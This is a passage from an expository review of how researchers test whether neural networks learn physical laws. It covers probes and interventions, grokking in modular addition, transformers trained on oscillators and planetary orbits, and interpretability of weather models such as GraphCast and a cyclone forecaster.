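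A probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. When a researcher trains a probe on a wide layer with random weights, the layer and probe together form a one-hidden-layer network with trained output weights, which can fit many functions of its inputs. Researchers should therefore compare the probe's score on the trained network with the score on an untrained copy.

A low probe score is also inconclusive. Some of the networks that Kantamneni and colleagues trained encoded w² instead of w. Because w² is the same for w and −w, a linear probe for w would score close to zero on such an encoding if positive and negative values were equally common.

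### Changing an internal quantity

An intervention on the activations tests whether the network uses the quantity. It has four steps:

1. Find the neurons, or the direction, that seem to carry the quantity.
2. Calculate from the physical law how the output should change if the quantity had a different value.
3. Run the network, put the new value in place of the old one, and let the later layers finish the computation.
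4. Compare the change in the output with the calculated one.

For a one-metre pendulum at 60 degrees, the law gives an angular acceleration of −8.487. If the researcher replaces the network's internal value for length with the one it has for a half-metre pendulum, the output should become −16.97. A network that uses only the mass would still give about −8.49, even if a probe could read the length accurately.

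Researchers also remove quantities inside the network by setting them to zero or to their average. If the predictions get worse, the network relied on something that was removed, but the result doesn't show how the network used it. Replacing a quantity with a different value is more informative because the physical law predicts a particular new output, which researchers can compare with the network's.

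Interventions need controls as much as probes do. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested several video generators on a rolling object, using only cases in which the object rolled left without intervention. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction for rightward motion made many of the objects roll right. An equal push along the leftward direction reversed none of them, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to cause the reversals.

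Some researchers who changed a network's activations measured the effect only with another probe. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), pushing activations along about 20 probe directions brought the encoded direction of motion to within 12 degrees of a target on average, as measured by a probe trained on separate data. With one to five directions, the error stayed above 50 degrees. This shows that a network can spread even a simple quantity over many dimensions, but it doesn't show that pushing the activations would change the network's predictions.

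*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a general theory of these tests. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if some translation from the network's activations to the model's variables makes every permitted intervention have the same effect in both. Intervening on the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

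One example is a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1, that answers yes if both pairs of inputs match or neither does, and no otherwise. Its first two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are both zero when the first pair matches. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair. A simple model of this computation has a variable for whether the first pair matches. For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, that variable is true and the answer is yes. Replacing the first two neurons' activations with those from an input that begins 1, 0 corresponds to changing the variable to false, so the simple model predicts the answer no. The network's answer also changes to no. For a network that predicts motion, the simple model would be a physical law, with variables such as length and force.

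### A network that adds by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually complete analysis of this kind. The network was a small transformer, the type behind most language models. It learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. Its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

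The network treats each number as a position on a clock face with 113 marks. It turns a into the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k, and does the same for b. It then combines them using

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and the matching identity for sines, which gives the sine and cosine of the combined angle. Finally, it scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which are largest when c is the right remainder. With a single k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 times as much as the right one. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer seldom scores well on all five.

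Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 hidden neurons, each with a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. If the account is right, ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, should carry all the useful information. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and deleting them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for giving all 113 answers equal probability.

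The network's progress during training is a good argument for looking inside it. It memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. It then gradually developed the rotation method until about pass 9,400. Its answers to new sums stayed poor during those 8,000 passes, so testing only the answers would have shown almost no progress. The answers improved suddenly afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised.

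Later studies found the same method in some other networks, but not all. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in a network that generates images of the answers. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

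A mechanism can also be simple in terms that nobody has thought to try. Networks that learned to multiply in this kind of arithmetic seemed to use a jumble of all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the jumble came from using an analysis suited to addition. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers amounts to adding their exponents, and the networks again turned out to be adding on a circle.

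Addition is a favourable case because it has an exact answer and the researchers could check every possible input. Nanda and colleagues note that the analysis took much manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

### How a transformer predicts an oscillator

Kantamneni and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They trained 25 small transformers on simulated masses on springs. From a series of positions x and velocities v at equal time steps Δt, each network had to predict the next position and velocity. Without friction, and with angular frequency ω, the exact answers are

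x cos ωΔt + (v/ω) sin ωΔt and v cos ωΔt − ωx sin ωΔt.

The four coefficients of x and v form a matrix called the matrix exponential. A network could also use a Taylor expansion, which approximates the next state from the current rates of change, or a linear multistep method, which combines rates of change from several earlier steps. Each method uses a different intermediate quantity, so the researchers looked for all three quantities inside the network.

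| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding quality and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation in the activations that the quantity explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the last row, they replaced a layer's activations with ones calculated from the quantity alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than always predicting the average. In another test, they changed the time step in the calculated activations, and the predictions followed the change most reliably with the matrix exponential.

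The probe scores alone don't establish that the networks use all three methods, because the three quantities are mathematically related and a network that encodes one partly encodes the others. When the researchers constructed artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the other two quantities scored about as well as they had in the real networks. The evidence for the other two methods may therefore be a by-product of encoding the matrix exponential.

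The matrix exponential is also the method one would expect. The other two methods are accurate only for short time steps, and some steps in the data were nearly as long as a full period. After one period, a mass released at position 1 is back at 1, but a third-order Taylor expansion puts it at −18.7. The matrix exponential computes the next state directly from the current one, without calculating the force, so a researcher who searched only for the force could have missed this method.

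The evidence has weaknesses. Seven networks failed to do better than always predicting the average, which is a low standard. In a simpler task, where the output was w times the input, the researchers tried to set the internal w to 0.5. This worked fully in 4 of 25 networks and partly in 5 others. Two of those 5 behaved as if w were sometimes 0.5 and sometimes −0.5, as expected if they encoded w². For oscillators with friction, the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in the activations, compared with 78% without friction. Kantamneni and colleagues are therefore cautious about how general their finding is.

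### Fluids and hurricanes

Models of real fluids are too large to analyse neuron by neuron. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied Walrus, a large transformer trained on simulations from many areas of physics. They averaged its activations over flows with vortices and over smooth flows, then subtracted the smooth-flow average from the vortex average. Adding this difference to the activations for a smooth flow produced vortices, and subtracting it from the activations for a flow with vortices removed the vortices. Producing vortices is stronger evidence than removing them, because Walrus predicts changes from one step to the next, and an intervention that merely suppressed all change would also leave a smooth flow smooth.

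They found similar directions for diffusion and for the speed of the simulation. The vortex direction also worked in other systems. In a simulated gas, it produced rotation along shock fronts, where vortices are expected. In a chemical reaction with no fluid flow, it turned moving spots into spirals.

Fear and colleagues say that these results increase their confidence that such models learn real physical principles. The transfer between systems suggests that Walrus has some general representation of rotation. But the team judged the results mainly by eye and had no physical law for how much a given push should change the flow. They leave open whether Walrus was simulating a valid disturbance, following altered but consistent physics, or just making the output look more like a vortex. When a flow was far from forming vortices naturally, the push needed to create one distorted the pressure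 and velocity so much that they were no longer physically possible.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) made a closer comparison with physical laws in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. They studied GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind that represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points, with 512 activations at each point. To make the activations easier to interpret, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the 512 activations at a point as a combination of at most 32 directions, called features, from a list of 4,096.

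One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cyclones found with the share of detections that were right, was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. When the researchers repeated the analysis on an untrained copy of GraphCast, they also found features with daily and yearly cycles, so such cycles are not evidence of learning. However, the untrained copy's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe instead of weather.

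They then raised or lowered the cyclone feature by 5%, 10% or 50% at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The higher they set it, the stronger the predicted storm. At +50% the storm grew without control, but at the other settings it followed roughly its usual path and weakened over land.

In a real hurricane, the inward push from the pressure gradient roughly balances v²/r + fv, where v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the eye and f describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the eye and Ida's latitude, raising the wind from 50 to 55 metres per second requires a pressure gradient about 20% steeper. When the researchers changed the feature moderately, the wind and pressure in GraphCast's forecasts kept this balance. They had altered only one internal number at each point, so the rest of the network must have adjusted the wind and pressure together.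 Another possible explanation they mention is that later layers repair a disturbed state by turning it back into a realistic storm. In that case the network would still contain information about how wind and pressure are related, but the cyclone feature would be less important than it seems.

The features also depend on the autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast and compared their features with 205 cyclones. The feature that best matched the cyclones' positions differed from one autoencoder to another, with typical F1 scores from 0.35 to 0.51. In all five, however, information about position and pressure was spread over several partly overlapping features. In deeper layers, the best features matched the storm's position six hours later better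 than its current position, which makes sense in a network that predicts six hours ahead. Liu and colleagues did not alter any features, and describe their results as "correspondence rather than use".

Even a feature that passes an intervention test is only one part of a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this field, explains that features describe activations in isolation, while behaviour comes from interactions among many parts across layers. Nobody has yet traced how GraphCast computes its cyclone feature from temperature, wind and humidity.

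### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network can fit all the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations.

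They also started from possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithm's steps under intervention. They tested two algorithms for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, though the decline levelled off after four tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on an interpretation. For a network that predicts forces for many masses and distances, an interpretation has to satisfy far more constraints, but the network is also far larger, and no one knows which effect is stronger.

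Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements, such as accounting for all the network's activations and showing that the parts left out of a circuit have no effect. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation just because it has one extra neuron.

Causal abstraction has a similar problem if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a translation can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. A flexible translation can then work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the activations and supplying the value the algorithm would calculate. The proof also assumes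 that each layer can produce every possible output, so after an intervention the translation can always select activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. Like the universal approximation theorem, this is an existence result about very flexible functions.

Their experiments show that training can find such translations. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to answer "Juana". With a flexible translation, a simple algorithm for this task matched untrained models perfectly under intervention, although those models could not do the task at all. With linear translations, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

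Restricting the translation to linear functions therefore removes much of the problem, because a linear function can do very little of the computation itself. However, the restriction would miss networks that encode w². *Parasite Features* (2026) also found that even linear translations can connect unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the grammatical number of a verb appeared to depend on the gender of its subject. Two useful safeguards are applying the same procedure to an untrained network and testing the translation on kinds of input not used to fit it.

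### Internal checks or new tasks

Since internal explanations are so hard to pin down, behaviour on new tasks is arguably the better test. Most people who use a physical model care whether it gives the right answer for a heavier star or a longer pendulum, and a mechanism matters mainly because it determines such answers. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities and make identical predictions. It would be odd to require a network to have only one valid explanation when classical mechanics has two formulations.

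This view is convincing for the first three senses of learning the physics, which concern only outputs. If a network responds correctly to every change in mass and length that anyone tries, failing to find a representation of force inside it is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the physics. The inductive bias probe also tests behaviour, by measuring how a trained network adapts to new tasks based on the same law.

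But nobody can try every change, and internal checks can show which ones to try. A network with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs of inputs that it might have confused, as happened with mass and length in the pendulum laboratory. If replacing the internal length has no effect on the prediction while replacing the internal mass does, the researcher knows to test that pair first. Hanging a heavier weight on the same rod would then confirm whether the network is using mass in place of length.

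## Can a network trained on orbits find Newton's law?

Planetary orbits are a good place to try these checks because physicists know the law and a computer can generate as many orbits as needed. They are also the classic case of a good description that came before the mechanism. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with a force. Several research groups have asked whether a neural network trained only to predict a planet's next position learns the ellipses or the force.

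Asking whether a network can find Newton's law is fair only if the data can distinguish that law from others, and data from some orbits cannot. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare inverse-square attraction with a force that grows in proportion to distance, like a spring's. If the two forces are equally strong at radius 1, a planet circling at that radius at the right speed follows the same path under both, so recording its orbit cannot reveal which force is acting. Releasing a body from rest at radius 2 does reveal a difference. In their units, the body's initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force, and after 0.4 units of time the two radii differ by 0.138. If each measurement has noise of 0.1, twelve releases are enough to identify the correct force 99% of the time.

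Ellipses are more informative than circles because the planet's distance from the Sun changes. A spring-like force also produces ellipses, but with the Sun at the centre instead of at a focus. If a network is trained on elliptical orbits of many sizes, its data therefore rule out a spring-like force, at least over the distances the planets cover.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues started the current debate with an experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, and left out the planets' pull on one another. They rounded every coordinate to one of 7,000 values between −50 and 50 astronomical units and wrote each system as a sequence of 1,000 positions, spaced a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the rest. Each rounded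 coordinate was a token, the unit a transformer reads, and there were 20 billion in total. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next tokens.

It became very good at this, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. When it predicted 100 steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, its mean squared error was about one thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it was.

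### The inductive bias probe

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities at one moment determine all later motion. Together they are called the state. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network which had learned this mechanics should fall back on the state when it has to learn something new from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe tests this as follows:

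1. Invent a small task. Take 100 orbits and label one point in each with a number that is a fixed weighted sum of the components of the state.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the task, which means continuing its training on the new examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 different tasks, starting from the original network each time.
5. For each pair of these other orbits, measure how far apart the predictions typically are. Compare the result with the same measure for a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

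If the network generalises from the state, the two measures should agree. For example, a planet may reach the same position with the same velocity around the same star in two sequences, one recorded weekly and the other every six months. Every weighted sum of the state gives these two points the same label, so the network should give them the same prediction in all 100 tasks, even if the earlier positions look very different. The probe compares pairs of predictions instead of scoring accuracy because more than one function of the state can fit the same 100 examples.

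The agreement was poor. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five force laws from one network

Vafa and colleagues then tested force directly. They fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our own solar system, supplying the true force vector at 1% of the points, and its predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems with one planet each. They took five samples of 1,000 predictions and ran symbolic regression on each, looking for a formula in the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r. The right answer is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search returned these:

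| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulations, it never exceeds 0.001, and the second formula is nearly constant.

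All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function of its inputs. Probably its predictions follow no short formula in these three variables, and the search returns a different formula for each sample because the errors differ. The formulas are therefore weak evidence that the network learned several laws, although Vafa and colleagues write that it extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws for each sample".

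The search found the correct law in all five samples when it used predictions from a comparison model given the true state, so it could find Newton's law when the predictions followed it. The comparison model was a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the force from the two training examples with the most similar states. It is a kind of lookup table with no law of gravity in it. Its success shows how easy the task becomes with the right variables, and that extracting a correct formula from a model's predictions does not prove that the model contains a corresponding mechanism.

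The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the comparison model received the planet's mass, m₁, as an input and the network received only positions. The network needed m₁ to calculate the force but could not work it out from positions, because a planet's mass has practically no effect on its path in these simulations. The force on the planet and its resistance to acceleration both grow in proportion to its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by adding two labelled points from each of the 1,000 test orbits to the fine-tuning data. Those points are enough to determine the product m₁m₂ for an orbit, but the network then had to remember a separate value for every orbit.

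Two of their other results are harder to explain this way. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses, and the network still failed. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, viewed from the centre of mass. In that frame, the ratio of the bodies' distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give their sum, so the positions determine the force. The formula from that network, m₁/exp(r), was also wrong.

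A smaller test gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path around a star at the origin and the strength of the force at 10 of 450 points. The models had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces. Within one system, the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from the star, so a model that guessed this form could have found the constant from the force at a single point. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

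### Did fine-tuning erase the law?

Fine-tuning changes the network whose knowledge it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this explains the poor results. They trained a transformer of the same size on the same kind of orbits, left its weights alone and fitted a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They then compared this with other methods on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range:

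| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the coordinates themselves | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The force was much easier to read from the activations than from the coordinates, but full fine-tuning removed this advantage. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the neurons that had changed most, but the star's mass was not. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network predicted a force nearly opposite to the true one.

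Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have already learned physics that it hadn't. Internò and colleagues studied a simulated supernova that none of their networks predicted well. A probe on the unchanged networks recovered the energy of the gas poorly, with correlations of about 0.2 or less. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned the energy during the test.

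These are good reasons not to use fine-tuning to measure what a network already knew, but they explain the original failure less convincingly. Internò and colleagues blame fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That fits the test on our solar system, but the network also failed the larger test, which used stars of many masses. They also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues chose for the solar-system test. A higher rate usually alters a network more.

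The probe is also far from showing that the unchanged network had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation in the force unexplained, and for Venus the correlation was only about 0.4. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's output, their best formula was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines. Their simplest formula was 1/(1/r + 1.16), which gets larger as the planet moves away from the Sun.

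Both groups could be right, because the linear probe measured what information can be read from the network, while Vafa and colleagues measured what information the network uses when it learns a new task.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accepted that the failure was real and tried to fix it. They simplified the data to one planet at a time orbiting a fixed star, which always had the same mass. Positions were sampled every 0.2 time units, in units where the force on a planet of mass 1 is 1/r². They then made three changes to the original method.

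**Continuous coordinates.** In the original transformer, each of the 7,000 rounded values started out as an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network had to learn from data that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to those lists in the released network, they recovered the coordinates with an R² of just 0.86, and points on a circle came out as four blurred clusters. In smaller experiments on sine waves, doubling the number of rounded values required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With continuous coordinates, the network doesn't have to learn which positions are close together, because neighbouring positions are already neighbouring numbers.

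**Noisy contexts.** A network that predicts continuous coordinates can go badly wrong when it runs on its own predictions. The first version often predicted that planets would fall into the Sun or fly off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training trained the network to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than rounded ones for every amount of data tested. Without noise, they could do worse than rounded ones when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that rounding worked better.

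**A short context.** The context is the set of earlier positions the network can use. Newton's law needs only two, the current position and the one before it, which together give the velocity. A transformer is normally given far more, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) explains that access to the full history removes any pressure to compress it into a compact state.

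Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that define an ellipse. The quantities for the ellipse were the lengths of its axes and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach and whose length equals the eccentricity.

| Positions in the context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
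| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

An R² of 0.9 means the probe's typical error is 32% of the quantity's standard deviation, compared with 3% for 0.999. Contexts of intermediate length gave intermediate scores. So the network seems to work more like Kepler when the context is long, fitting an ellipse and continuing it, and more like Newton when the context is short.

The Kepler-like network also predicts held-out orbits more accurately, so anyone who chose between the two on that basis would discard the network that represents force more precisely.

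Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of a long context to noise. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, and small errors in the last two positions make its speed look 1% too high. Even a network that applied Newton's law perfectly would put the planet about 0.3 units from its true position after 50 steps. Averaging over a hundred positions removes most of this error. The long context helps by giving a better estimate of the planet's current motion, and a method that combined this estimate with Newton's law could have both advantages.

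In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that the Kepler-like network has not failed, since several models can predict the same motion equally well, and people can follow a flying ball without solving Newton's equations. More varied tasks could favour a Newtonian model, because ellipses don't help predict chaotic motion. This seems right for prediction. But Liu also describes the original transformer as having learned Kepler's laws, and the evidence for ellipses comes from the modified networks, not from the original, whose map of space was blurred.

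A model can also match one of Kepler's laws precisely without showing any evidence of a force. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model, trained on simulated orbits without physical labels, whose internal frequencies vary with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. But any model that reproduces the orbits accurately must get their frequencies right, whether it uses forces or circles upon circles.

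### What the force probe may be reading

The R² of 0.999 for force needs care, because a planet's acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, is nearly a linear combination of three successive positions:

acceleration at t ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)]/Δt².

The short-context network receives a planet's position vectors r(t − Δt) and r(t) and predicts r(t + Δt). If a linear probe can read all three positions from the activations, it can also read [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)]/Δt², which approximates the planet's acceleration. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, this formula gives an acceleration of magnitude 0.997, and the true value is 1. A network that found the next position in a lookup table would pass the probe just as well on that orbit.

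Internò and colleagues derived a bound that raises the same worry, although they present it as a reason to trust linear probes. For the change in a physical quantity from one step to the next, the best probe's mean squared error is at most

C₁ε + C₂K²V + a term of order Δt⁴,

where ε is the network's own prediction error, K measures how strongly the quantity curves as a function of the state, V is the variance of the states, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If K is small, accurate prediction is almost enough to guarantee that the probe succeeds, so its success adds little to what the predictions had already shown. Gravity curves sharply near the Sun, which makes K large. The bound then guarantees much less, and a successful probe is more informative.

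The same is true of the three-position formula. Liu and colleagues simulated orbits as small as a = 0.5, where a is half the long axis, and as eccentric as 0.8. A planet on such an orbit comes within 0.1 of the Sun, where the acceleration is 100. If one of the recorded positions is there, the formula gives only 19. R² counts errors in large values heavily, so if the test orbits included such close passes, differences between positions could hardly have produced a score of 0.999. Accurate prediction alone therefore probably does not explain such a score, especially since the long-context network predicts better but has the lower score for force.

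Since the star's mass never changes in these data, the force depends only on the planet's position, so a probe might also recover much of it from an untrained copy of the network. For the same reason, the network could not have learned how the force varies with the star's mass.

To find out whether the network uses the force, a researcher would have to change the force's value inside the network. On the circular orbit of radius 1, the force moves the next position inwards by Δt² = 0.04, so halving it should shift the predicted position outwards by 0.02. If the prediction did not change, the network would be computing the next position in some other way.

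### Supplying the laws of motion

A neural network had already led researchers to the law of gravity before this debate began. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a graph network, similar to the ones Cranmer and colleagues used, on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies, which were the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The positions were half an hour apart. The small network for each pair of bodies took as input the displacement between them and one adjustable number per body. The researchers designed the model to apply the resulting vector to one body and its opposite to the other, then divide the sum of the vectors on each body by that body's number.

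Those steps are Newton's third and second laws, so the vector had to act as a force and the number as a mass. The network also learned from accelerations, while the transformers learned from positions.

The graph network predicted accelerations with an error of about 0.2%, although its orbits began to drift after several months. Its estimated masses were off by 9.1% on average. Symbolic regression on the small network then tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's, an attraction proportional to m₁m₂/r². Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with this formula and refitted the masses, which cut the average error to 1.6%. The resulting orbits were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses, and much more accurate than the graph network's.

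The largest errors were in the masses of bodies that hardly affect any others. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so very little in the data depends on their masses. The problem was more extreme in the transformer's training data, where the planets did not pull on one another at all.

Lemos and colleagues write that their result was only possible because of what they supplied. Besides the two laws of motion, they gave the network distances on a logarithmic scale and rotated the solar system at random during training, so that it would not treat any direction as special. The symbolic search could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and received the distance as an input. The data were also unusually clean, because they came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates positions from a numerical model of gravity fitted to observations. The method still had to find how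 the force depends on the masses and the distance. That is a smaller discovery than Newton's, but a real one, because nothing in the network's design favours 1/r² over 1/r³.

The graph network learned from one solar system and the transformer from ten million, so a shortage of data probably does not explain why the transformer failed. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which piece of built-in knowledge mattered most. Liu and colleagues built in much less knowledge, and none of their three changes involves force. Still, they chose a context of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two. In the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton*, they conclude that the correct model is "impossible to learn" without such general assumptions, but tests on a few transformers cannot establish that.

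A sudden push would show whether the two networks also behave differently. Suppose the push makes a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 move 10% faster. Its new orbit takes 42% longer, and both orbits lie within the training range. The short-context network needs only the first two positions after the push to predict the new orbit. At that moment, the long-context network's context still contains 98 positions from the old circle. If this network fits one ellipse to all the positions in its context, its predictions should stay close to the old circle until most of those 98 have dropped out.

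## Evidence from weather and video models

The orbit networks learned from simulations in which continuing an ellipse was enough to predict a planet's next position. Weather models learn from much more varied data, with no comparable shortcut. Most train on ERA5, a record of global weather that combines decades of observations with a physics-based model. A typical network predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as input for the next. If varied data push networks towards learning the physics, the effect should appear in weather models.

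### Forecasts that beat physics-based models

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, August 2026) introduced WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model for hurricanes and other tropical cyclones. The researchers trained it on about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, using only data from before each test year.

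The DeepMind model's average error in predicting a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres in 2023 and 2024. The error was 370 kilometres for the leading physics-based global model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and 335 kilometres for GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model. Three days ahead, its wind-speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, an American physics-based model designed for hurricanes. Physics-based models took about ten years to improve by that much.

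Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that in the 2026 season up to early September, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than all other publicly available models. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days, and roughly matched the center's forecasts of storm strength.

These impressive forecasts don't show which mechanism, if any, the model has learned. Meteorologists think a cyclone's strength depends heavily on small-scale processes around its core. The DeepMind model has grid points about 28 kilometres apart, which is too coarse to resolve the strongest winds. HAFS simulates the core in far more detail, yet its forecasts were worse. Alet and colleagues conclude that large-scale weather data contain more information about intensity than people had recognised. Physics-based models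 still contribute something, because at long lead times an average of existing intensity forecasts did better than the DeepMind model alone.

### Removing strong storms from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. (A gray swan is a physically possible event absent from the historical record.) They used FourCastNet, an early global weather model that takes relatively little compute to train.

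A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens. For one version of the network, the researchers removed from the training data every moment between 1979 and 2015 when pressure was below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa.

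| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and barely passed 980 |
| Strong cyclones removed only in the western Pacific | Pacific storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
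| Strong cyclones removed only in the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

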